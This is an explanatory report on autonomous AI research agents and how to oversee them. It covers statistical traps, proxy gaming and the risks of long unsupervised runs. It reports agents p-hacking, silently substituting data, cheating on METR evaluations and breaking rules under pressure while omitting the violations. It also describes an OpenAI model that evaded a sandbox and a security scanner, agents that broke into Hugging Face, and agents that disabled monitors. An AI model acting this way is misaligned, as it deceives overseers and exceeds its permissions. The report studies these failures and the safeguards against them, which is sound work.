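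The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem about finite groups, a kind of algebraic structure. The question was whether every finite group can be defined by a list of rules in which each rule is needed to keep the group finite. Agents wrote a proof, and a reviewing agent found a flaw in it. Lackenby read both, thought the strategy was clever, and knew how to fill the gap. He explained the correction, and the system wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes. He then extended the result and asked for another review, which found two minor problems.

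This is a clear example of a person rescuing work that the agents had marked as a failure. But it is a selected success, and Zheng and colleagues report that other users found the system less effective. They also tested the system on benchmark problems without a user, but didn't compare the same problems with and without user steering. Lackenby thinks the system works best for users who know the area, which fits the AutoLabs result.

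### When users approve and interrupt

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

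Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and people interrupt more on those. Users who found the agent unhelpful would also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

People interrupted the agent most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. An agent that asks when it is unsure could save people from watching it constantly, although the AutoLabs study shows that this depends on who answers.

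These figures are only indirect evidence about long research projects. They come from one company's product, Claude did the classifying, and half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

### The case for stepping back

A laboratory can sit idle at night and at weekends if it has to wait for people. *AgentChemist* (2026) describes a robotic platform that ran for up to eight hours without human intervention. Its tests covered weighing solids and titration, which involves gradually adding a liquid until a reaction is complete. If someone had to approve every step of such routine work, the robot would save them much less time.

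People can also steer research badly. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that AI researchers had held their field back by building in their own ideas, and that methods relying on more computing power eventually did better. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) expects the same in biology, where automated laboratories could replace elegant hypotheses with trial and error on a huge scale. His article is an opinion column and does not directly compare the two approaches.

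Some experimental evidence supports less human involvement, since Chen and colleagues' agents gained little from starting with a human idea. Human rankings can also be inconsistent. When Ghareeb and colleagues showed experts the same pair of drug hypotheses again, the experts made the same choice 61% of the time, compared with 88% for the language model that ranked the hypotheses. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, and switching between two equally good hypotheses does no harm.

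Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent improved during this period, so people may have intervened less because it needed less help.

### The case for staying involved

People who are less involved in the research may start to approve work without examining it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and that frequent requests lead people to stop paying close attention. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the 93% doesn't prove carelessness. The share of harmful requests that users reject would be a better measure. The reported loss of attention still suggests that a laboratory should ask people for fewer approvals and give them more time for each.

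Checking a finished result can also be harder than following the work. Zheng and colleagues found that agents sometimes revised a flawed argument until the AI reviewer could no longer detect the error, and that people could find such arguments hard to untangle too. Mathematicians also tend to associate neat typesetting with rigour, but language models can produce neatly typeset proofs that are wrong. The co-mathematician therefore adds margin notes showing where each claim came from and which parts the reviewers disputed.

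Loss of skill is a longer-term worry. Zheng and colleagues argue that mathematicians learn which parts of a project are solid by drafting and commenting on it, and that they may lose this understanding when agents do the work out of sight. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't measure whether users' skills declined. Lackenby could repair the proof and the AutoLabs expert could improve the protocols because they already knew their fields. Researchers who only approve an agent's work may have fewer chances to develop that knowledge, so a laboratory that depends on expert review has a reason to keep training people to do the experiments and analysis themselves.

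## How can an agent draw false conclusions from real data?

An agent can record every measurement correctly and still reach a false conclusion. It may pick the luckiest of many results, test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it, raise a score that no longer reflects the real goal, or explain away results it didn't expect. A reviewer who reads only the final report can easily miss these errors, because its numbers are real.

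### The luckiest of many results

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 equally good protein recipes, and its readings have a standard deviation of 10%. By chance, the highest reading will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the true yield, so the top recipe will look about 32% better than average even though it is no better. Measuring each recipe four times and averaging the results halves the standard deviation, which reduces the false gain to about 16%.

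| Equally good recipes | Apparent gain of the best, one reading each | Four readings each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 8% |
| 100 | 25% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 19% |

Recipes differ in their true yields, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If true yields have a standard deviation of 5%, the best of 1,000 single readings looks 36% better than average, but the recipe behind it is only about 7% better. With four readings per recipe, the winner looks 23% better and is about 11% better. Repeating measurements therefore helps the agent choose a better recipe and estimate its yield more accurately.

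Retesting the winner removes the bias if the laboratory reports only the retest, because the luck that put the recipe on top doesn't carry over to a new measurement. Averaging the retest with one original reading would keep half of the bias. Retesting 20 recipes once each and reporting the highest result would create a new bias, of about 19% if the recipes were all equally good.

### A research agent that has to retest its winners

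In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) built retests into a system that runs machine-learning experiments. Its agent, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, trains small neural networks to steer a simulated spacecraft by copying the manoeuvres of an exact but slower program. One task is to reach a target by any path, and the other is to dock without entering a forbidden zone. Each training run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the network's initial weights, so scores vary slightly between runs with the same settings.

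Each round works as follows:

1. The agent reads a description of the problem and the results so far.
2. It proposes new training settings, along with a hypothesis, the mechanism it expects and a numerical result that would count as failure.
3. A program rejects repeats and any change outside the permitted settings, then runs the experiment.
4. The program compares the score with the previous best and labels the result confirmed, regressed or within noise.

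If the agent hasn't reached the target, it can give up only after at least six experiments covering four kinds of setting. Its best results then go through an audit. A program trains with the original settings on ten seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. It retrains the leading candidates with ten new seeds and reports the average, which must beat the original by at least two standard deviations. In the docking task, the runs from every seed must also stay out of the forbidden zone. Finally, the program undoes the agent's changes one at a time to test which ones mattered.

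The docking task shows why the retest was necessary. The best single run scored 0.33 (lower is better), but the same settings averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds, and the scores varied widely. A larger network averaged 0.38 with much less variation, so it was chosen in the audit instead. In the other task, the audit also replaced the settings behind the best single run with more reliable ones, which left the spacecraft an average of 10 centimetres from its target instead of 4 metres.

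An agent that undoes its changes one at a time can wrongly conclude that some of them don't matter. In the task without a forbidden zone, undoing any one of four changes appeared to make no difference, but undoing all four together nearly doubled the remaining distance.

The audit improved the choice of settings in both tasks. The audit was hardly needed to show that the agent had made progress, because the gains were 15 and 5 times the standard deviation of the original scores. Jain and Linares ran the agent only once on each task, so the study can't show how reliably the search finds good settings.

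### Testing many hypotheses on the same data

Scientists often judge a finding by its p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 genes, 50 of which affect drug resistance, and its test detects 80% of real effects. It will find 40 of the 50, but about 48 of the other 950 genes (5%) will also pass, so more than half of its discoveries will be wrong.

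The simplest remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the threshold becomes 0.005%, which keeps the chance of any false positive to about 5%. The agent will miss more real effects, however, and the correction works only if it counts every test it could have reported.

The number of comparisons becomes unclear when an agent chooses its analysis after seeing results. It might compare growth rates, then final cell counts, then only the plates from the second week, and report whichever comparison is significant. Researchers call this p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes the traditional safeguard, preregistration, in which researchers commit to their measures and analysis plan before they collect the data.

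Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often agents report effects that don't exist. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each recorded after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the analysis.

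GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 98% of the data sets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. A test chosen in advance would find one about 5% of the time. Running 18 independent tests, one for each outcome at each date, would produce at least one significant result in only 60% of data sets, so some of the agents probably tried more analyses than that.

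The tests were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's finished programs on new data that contained no effect, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant. The error came from using the same data to choose an analysis and to test it. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

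A laboratory can avoid testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it by splitting the data, forming the hypothesis on one part and testing it on the other. An agent working in a closed loop can do better, because its next round of experiments supplies new data. It must then test the hypothesis on the new results alone.

#### Replaying the agent

When new data are unavailable, Gunsilius and colleagues propose replaying the agent. A program resets the agent, gives it random subsets of the data and records how often it chooses its original analysis. If the agent chooses that analysis mainly when it gives a low p-value, the original p-value was too low.

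One test of this correction used data from a 1994 study of fast-food jobs and the minimum wage, on which GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.025. In replays on subsets of the data, it chose the same analysis 12.6% of the time when the subset gave a p-value of 0.025 or lower, and 7.2% of the time otherwise. It was therefore 1.72 times as likely to choose the analysis when the p-value was that low as it was overall, so the corrected p-value is 1.72 × 0.025, or 0.043.

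In the simulated trials, the replay method reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three real studies, to which the team had added a treatment that did nothing, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. The method also misses real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, it detected the effect only 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. Each finding also required 240 to 640 extra runs of the agent, so repeating the experiment may be simpler for a laboratory that can do so.

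#### Choosing models by their test scores

Agents that build machine-learning models can make the same mistake. Researchers normally choose between models using one set of data and keep a separate test set for a single final check. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined whether two older automated systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, followed this rule.

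Researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst, and reversed their test scores so that the worst experiment appeared to have the best score. The other scores stayed the same, so a system that ignored the test set would have made the same choices as before. The AI Scientist v2 instead chose the worst experiment 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory did so 10% of the time, up from 1%. A program could prevent this by hiding the test scores until the system has made its choice.

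#### Does the agent's point of view matter?

An agent's assigned opinions might also affect which analysis it chooses. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents with different personas explored different analyses of the same data, and that many of their reports passed a review of their methods. In a similar experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues, 13 of 18 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with an anti-immigration persona found that immigration significantly reduced support for welfare, while 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found that it significantly increased support.

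The persona's effect disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. But both were among the models that found many false effects in the employment data, so a model that resists a persona can still favour significant results.

### When the score stops matching the goal

A proxy measure is the quantity an agent measures and optimises in place of what the researchers want. In the yeast laboratory, the agent uses the cloudiness of a culture as a proxy for the number of living cells. A compound that kills yeast keeps the culture clear, but one that makes living cells clump together and sink might also keep it clear.

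Choosing the results with the best scores makes an agent much more likely to be misled by a flawed measurement. Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 compounds to find ones that kill yeast, using reduced cloudiness as the sign that the yeast has died. Ten compounds kill the yeast and reduce cloudiness by 90%, while ten others only make it clump and reduce cloudiness by 95%. A compound picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being one that only causes clumping, but the ten with the best scores all do. Repeating the same test wouldn't reveal the error, because those compounds would cause clumping again. The laboratory needs a different measurement, such as examining the yeast under a microscope.

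An agent can also raise its score by breaking the rules of the task. METR (2026) encountered this when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With METR's standard agent software, the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts, as R&D World reports:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
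|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (uncertainty range 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours |

Counting an attempt as a failure because the model cheated may underrate the model, since it might have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out discards data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR doesn't consider any of these three approaches a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but this gives little reason to doubt the finding, because it is unflattering to OpenAI.

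### Feedback that shows what the score leaves out

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, tested a way to keep agents from chasing a misleading score. Their agents ran simulated optical experiments of three kinds: shaping a laser beam, measuring an object's shape by projecting patterns onto it, and reconstructing a light wave from interference fringes. The set-up keeps three kinds of information separate:

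- The visible score summarises progress in one number. In the shape task, it can rise when the agent covers more of the surface, even if the added depth readings are invalid.
- The residuals are separate numbers that show how far the experiment departs from particular physical conditions. One might report unusable depth readings, and another might report light outside the intended area.
- The hidden reference is the correct answer, such as the object's true shape. A program uses it to judge the agent's work, but the agent never sees the comparison and so can't optimise for it.

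Xu and colleagues counted how often a decision raised the visible score without improving the result measured against the hidden reference. They gave some agents the score alone and others the score with the residuals. They also varied the instruction, asking either for the next valid step or for an immediate increase in the score.

| Feedback | Neutral instruction | Told to raise the score |
|---|---|---|
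| Score only | 23.6% of decisions | 39.0% |
| Score and residuals | 0.9% | 1.9% |

The residuals helped most when the agent could see each one separately. The agent can tell from a single total that something is wrong, but not what to fix. In another comparison, the rate of false gains was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% when the agent also received the residuals combined into one number, and 2.3% with separate residuals.

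The agents with residuals also completed more of the tasks. Across 270 new problems, they reached the physical target and stayed there in 75.8% of cases, compared with 34% to 60% for four other strategies. One of these strategies gave the agent meaningless numbers that looked like residuals, similar to the random-label control. The agents with residuals also used less of their experimental budget, 62% on average compared with 71% to 86% for the other strategies.

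The language model contributed little to these gains. A fixed rule that chose steps from the same residuals used only about one percentage point more of the budget overall. The rule did slightly better than the language model in familiar conditions but slightly worse in unfamiliar ones. A version of Bayesian optimisation that accounts for physical limits also matched the agents' budget use in familiar conditions, and stronger methods of this kind ended with slightly better physical results.

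Xu and colleagues transferred some of the chosen procedures to real instruments. In the main shape-measuring set-up, the agent's procedure used 60% of the available projections, compared with 96% for a standard sequence. But the agent made its decisions in simulation and received no residuals from the instruments, so the study doesn't show how well residuals prevent false gains on real equipment. People also have to know which conditions to check. If nobody thought to measure clumping in the yeast laboratory, the agent would have no residual to reveal it.

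### Misread instruments and explained-away failures

An agent may misinterpret an instrument's readings. The A-Lab's software, for example, mistook known disordered materials for new ordered ones. Including samples with known results in every batch can reveal a faulty instrument or calculation, but this is less useful when two explanations predict the same reading. The agent then needs a second measurement for which the explanations predict different results.

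An agent can make a useless treatment look effective by explaining away its failures. Suppose a compound does nothing, and in ten tests the treated yeast grows better than the control five times and worse five times. If the agent blames contamination for three of the bad results and removes them, the compound will appear to have worked in five of seven tests. The contamination may be real, but the agent had no reason to look for it in the five good results. The laboratory should set its rules for excluding data before the experiment and apply them to every result.

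A failure criterion written in advance serves a similar purpose. If an agent has stated that a yield below 2 grams per litre would count against its hypothesis, it can't easily describe a yield of 1.5 as encouraging. Jain and Linares required their agent to write such a criterion before every run but never tested it without this requirement, so their study shows the value of retesting with new seeds but not whether the written criteria helped. The reasoning behind the criteria is sound, and they take almost no effort to write.

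#### What the final report leaves out

Luo and colleagues found that automated systems can also change the data without saying so. They gave The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory a classification task in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were deliberately wrong, so even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory made such undisclosed substitutions in two of its 20 runs. The researchers found no sign that either system had looked at the test answers during training, and they attribute the substitutions in The AI Scientist v2 to a preference for quick ways to get a high score.

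Evidence on newer agents is mixed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines misattributed numbers in papers by research agents, cites two case studies from 2026 in which agents reported real results selectively instead of inventing them. It also cites work showing that agents may defend a mechanism their own data contradict. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to look for the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The agents' estimates hardly changed, but one agent became less strict when drawing a verdict from its estimates. Its conclusion would therefore have misled a reader more than its estimates.

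Kirgis and colleagues read all the code and model records from their two long research runs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Some of the team's collaborators thought settling on a negative result too early was a similar fault. An agent that gives up after a weak test can wrongly report that an idea doesn't work, and perhaps nobody will try it again.

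Reviewers need the full record to catch most of these problems. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to check papers by the two automated systems for four kinds of fault. Half the papers contained the fault in question. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Luo and colleagues had planted some of the faults, and faults that arise naturally may be harder to spot.

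Even with the full record, the reviewing model missed 22% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound papers. If one paper in ten had a fault, the model would correctly flag about 8 of every 100 papers and wrongly flag 27. A laboratory could use such a reviewer to decide which runs a person should examine first, but that person would need to confirm the fault before the laboratory threw out a result.

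## Why are long runs harder to keep within bounds?

A longer run gives the agent more chances, often when nobody is watching, to do something the laboratory may not be able to undo, such as deleting another team's data or publishing a confidential result. By contrast, the laboratory can correct a false conclusion once someone finds the error.

### Rare actions in a long run

Suppose each action has a probability p of being something the agent's users would never have allowed. The chance that n actions include at least one of these is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, a run of 5,000 actions has a 39% chance of including at least one.

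| Actions in the run | Chance if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if p is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 2% |

Short tests often miss low violation rates. An agent that averages one violation per 10,000 actions would complete a 1,000-action test without a violation about 90% of the time. To keep the chance of any violation in a 5,000-action run below 1%, the rate would have to be below about one in 500,000.

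If unacceptable actions cluster, as research errors do, fewer runs will contain any. If they came in groups of five at the same average rate, they would appear in only about 10% of the 5,000-action runs. The risk may also grow during a run, because an agent that tries the permitted methods first will reach the doubtful ones only after the others have failed.

Harm can also come from a sequence of actions that each look harmless. An agent might have permission to read patient records and to post charts on a public website. Both actions are routine, but a chart drawn from the records could identify a patient. A person who approves one action at a time could easily miss the connection. That person may also be away most of the time, because a supervisor who works 40 hours a week is present for only 24% of a run that continues day and night.

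### Agents under instructions to finish

An agent whose work is blocked can stop and report the problem or look for a way around it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models with publicly available weights handle this choice, using 97 office scenarios in which the agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule. For example, a finance procedure requires two signatures for a payment, and the payment tool shows only one. Nobody was available to approve an exception, so the right course was to do the permitted part of the work, then stop and report the problem.

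The team ran each task with and without pressure to finish. The pressure came from instructions to complete the job and up to six automatic messages telling the agent to continue if it stopped early. The team also varied where the agent found the rule.

| Where the rule appeared | Runs that broke it, without pressure | Runs that broke it, with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
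| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure broke a document rule, the rule had already appeared on their screens 98% of the time. In 87 of the 98 cases that a second language model examined, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning. Agents usually cited the user's goal as their reason for going ahead, and their final reports often didn't mention the violation.

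Pressure also raised the typical number of tool calls from 22 to 41, so some of the extra violations may have happened because the agent had more opportunities to commit them. But half of them happened before any automatic message arrived, when the agent had only its initial instructions to finish.

Where the rule appeared mattered more than the pressure did, so a laboratory that relies on its safety manual would benefit from repeating the important rules in the agent's instructions. Results also varied widely by model. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke rules given in documents in 1% of runs, while gpt-oss-120b broke them in 90%. The percentages don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because every scenario forced a conflict and gave the agent nobody to ask.

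Performance targets can have a similar effect. In Li (2025), *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, 12 models worked through 40 scenarios with such targets, and most models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints at least 25% of the time.

### Side effects of a better score

A score that measures the wrong thing can mislead an agent, as with the compounds that made yeast clump. An accurate score can still leave out the harm the agent does in raising it. Pan and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and called it in-context reward hacking. The model's weights stay fixed, but the results of its earlier attempts push it towards harmful behaviour that nobody requested.

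*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the original experiments. In one, an agent based on GPT-4 revised Twitter posts to attract more engagement, and the posts became more toxic. In the other, an agent based on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task. Both agents were improving on the measures they had been given, which didn't penalize toxicity or the loss of protected files.

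Wan and colleagues repeated the Twitter experiment with four models. Toxicity rose over successive revisions in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 76% with GPT-4, 69% with Qwen2.5 and 85% with Llama 3.1. Chance alone would produce a rise in about half the runs, but the upward trend was statistically significant for all four models. In a second set of simulated tasks, in which agents used software tools, the models behaved unsafely in 22% to 33% of cases.

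The team then had each model write three to five safety constraints before starting. A program generated several possible outputs, combined and revised them, and chose one that balanced safety with effectiveness. If every option broke a constraint, the program stopped the run. With GPT-4, toxicity rose in 37% of Twitter runs, down from 76%. Writing the constraints without the later selection lowered the share to 42%, so most of the improvement came from the step that needs the least computation. However, all four models are now old, and another language model estimated engagement in place of real readers.

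Newer models still have related problems. *COBALT* (2026) gave recent models incorrect test cases for programs they were writing. Even the latest models often followed the faulty feedback instead of keeping their correct programs. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that such failures follow from having capable models optimise a proxy measure, whatever the details of their training.

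Training and design still seem to make a large difference. The safety company Gray Swan measured how often current models exploit loopholes to score well without completing a task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures cover cheating but not the side effects of honest work, and 25 scenarios are too few to establish that the best models are safe over long runs.

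### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives the most detailed account of these problems in a working agent. It describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. A small number of OpenAI's staff used the model under monitoring. It ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can affect. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the sandbox's limits, but this one often kept trying.

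In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a technique that significantly improved the result. Its instructions were to post results only to OpenAI's internal Slack, but the contest rules required participants to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest rules. Earlier models had given up on the submission, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the result.

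OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of these came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leaked technique was harmless, but closing the submission couldn't make the technique private again.

The model followed a document in its environment instead of its user's instruction, while the agents that Lee and colleagues tested mostly did the opposite. In both cases, the agents followed whichever instruction let them complete the task, although one incident is not enough to establish a pattern.

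In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised the next one and told the user that it was avoiding the scanner. OpenAI uses this case to argue that each step can look acceptable even when no one would have approved the whole sequence.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model because of incidents like these. Before restoring limited access, it made four changes:

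- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models had become worse at this during long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is crossing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had stepped in.

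OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI published no detection rate, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. Some of the "low-severity" ratings are also debatable. In one case, the model tried to get into other employees' machines without good reason. In another, it ran a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, which did no harm because it timed out.

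### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They were trying to get a better score on the test, and no person had directed the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 700 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI discovered the agents' role about a week later.

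OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies attempts to cheat on the test as a primary cause of the incident, along with the agents' refusal to give up on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Wijk and colleagues, of the evaluators METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, so the attack could not have improved their results.

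Neither account suggests that the agents set out to harm Hugging Face, but some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, while others refused. The independent inquiry was limited because OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The records were also so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

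### Narrow permissions and limits on time

Narrow permissions limit the damage from an unacceptable action, however likely it is. For example, an agent that can't write to another team's files can't delete them. OpenAI tightened its restrictions after 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access that its task didn't allow. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

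The models now train on stored copies of web pages, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). But the system still needs some network connections, and OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps.

Limits on time and spending are easy to set, but they reduce risk only if reaching one leads to a change, such as a person reviewing the work or the agent losing access it no longer needs. Without such a change, dividing the 5,000-action run into ten runs of 500 cuts the risk of each to about 5%, but the risk across all ten is still 39%. Limits can also end a run that has stopped making honest progress. OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning had driven most of the July incident, so a lower limit might have ended many of those runs earlier. It might also have prevented the geometry result, which came from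 a model built to keep working.

### Monitoring the whole sequence

OpenAI has extended its monitoring since July. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system in which probes first read a model's internal activity, a language model then reviews its behaviour, agents investigate suspicious cases, and humans respond at the end.

Layers like these are meant to catch problems without constantly interrupting the work. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of unacceptable actions in time to stop them. In the 5,000-action example, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 39% to about 5%. But if the monitor also flags one in 1,000 acceptable actions, it will raise about five false alarms per run, or roughly ten for each real problem. People may then dismiss its warnings, just as they pay less attention when permission requests are frequent. OpenAI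 made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

A monitor also has to be running. Before July, OpenAI already monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI tested the system on an incident it had already studied, which is easier than catching an unfamiliar one.

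Many monitors read the model's written reasoning, which may leave out the important part. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examines cases in which an agent's code cheats but its reasoning doesn't mention the cheating or presents it as legitimate. Monitors can also fail. In October 2026, Rao reported in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that agents had switched off one of OpenAI's safeguards. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood separately found weaknesses that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

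### Stopping a run and pausing a programme

Some warnings in 2026 came early enough to act on but led to no effective response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance.

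OpenAI responded with a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity behind a most severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September, a model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog consulted an outside chatbot without permission. Exame reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Staff had expected an automatic stop, and its failure caused confusion. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 actions in that time, so an automatic stop needs regular testing.

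Agents also need an acceptable way to stop by themselves. OpenAI is training its models to recognise broken or impossible tasks and then ask for help or end the run. This is difficult because the training could also make models give up on hard problems, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned their best research ideas too soon.

A developer can also pause a whole programme. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the September pause was OpenAI's second in three months and that the company expects to need more. The September pause lasted 11 days. Anthropic says it has delayed the early training of one recent model to strengthen security, according to Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026). The same article relays reports of disputes inside both companies over whether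 to release, or even train, their next models, and voluntary pauses depend on how such disputes are resolved.

### Outside evaluators

In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
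- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training.

The evaluators may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, which reveal far more than an outsider can learn from a finished model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But OpenAI grants the access, and the evaluators have not reported yet. They will also be slower than the agents they study. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation of an incident to take weeks or months.

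### How large is the remaining risk?

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI considers its protections sufficient to continue because of a combination of safeguards, including alignment training, sandboxes, programs that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. Besides the replays and the monitoring results, the company has tested how likely a model is to attack infrastructure during the cybersecurity test. That likelihood can fall more than 100-fold when the model has the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get.

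If a reduction of that size applied to the one-in-10,000 rate, the risk in a 5,000-action run would fall from 39% to 0.5%. But 100 such runs would together have a 39% chance of at least one unacceptable action, and a large developer carries out far more runs than that. OpenAI's figure also comes from only one kind of test. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that each of its methods has gaps and discusses the problem of models detecting that they are being tested.

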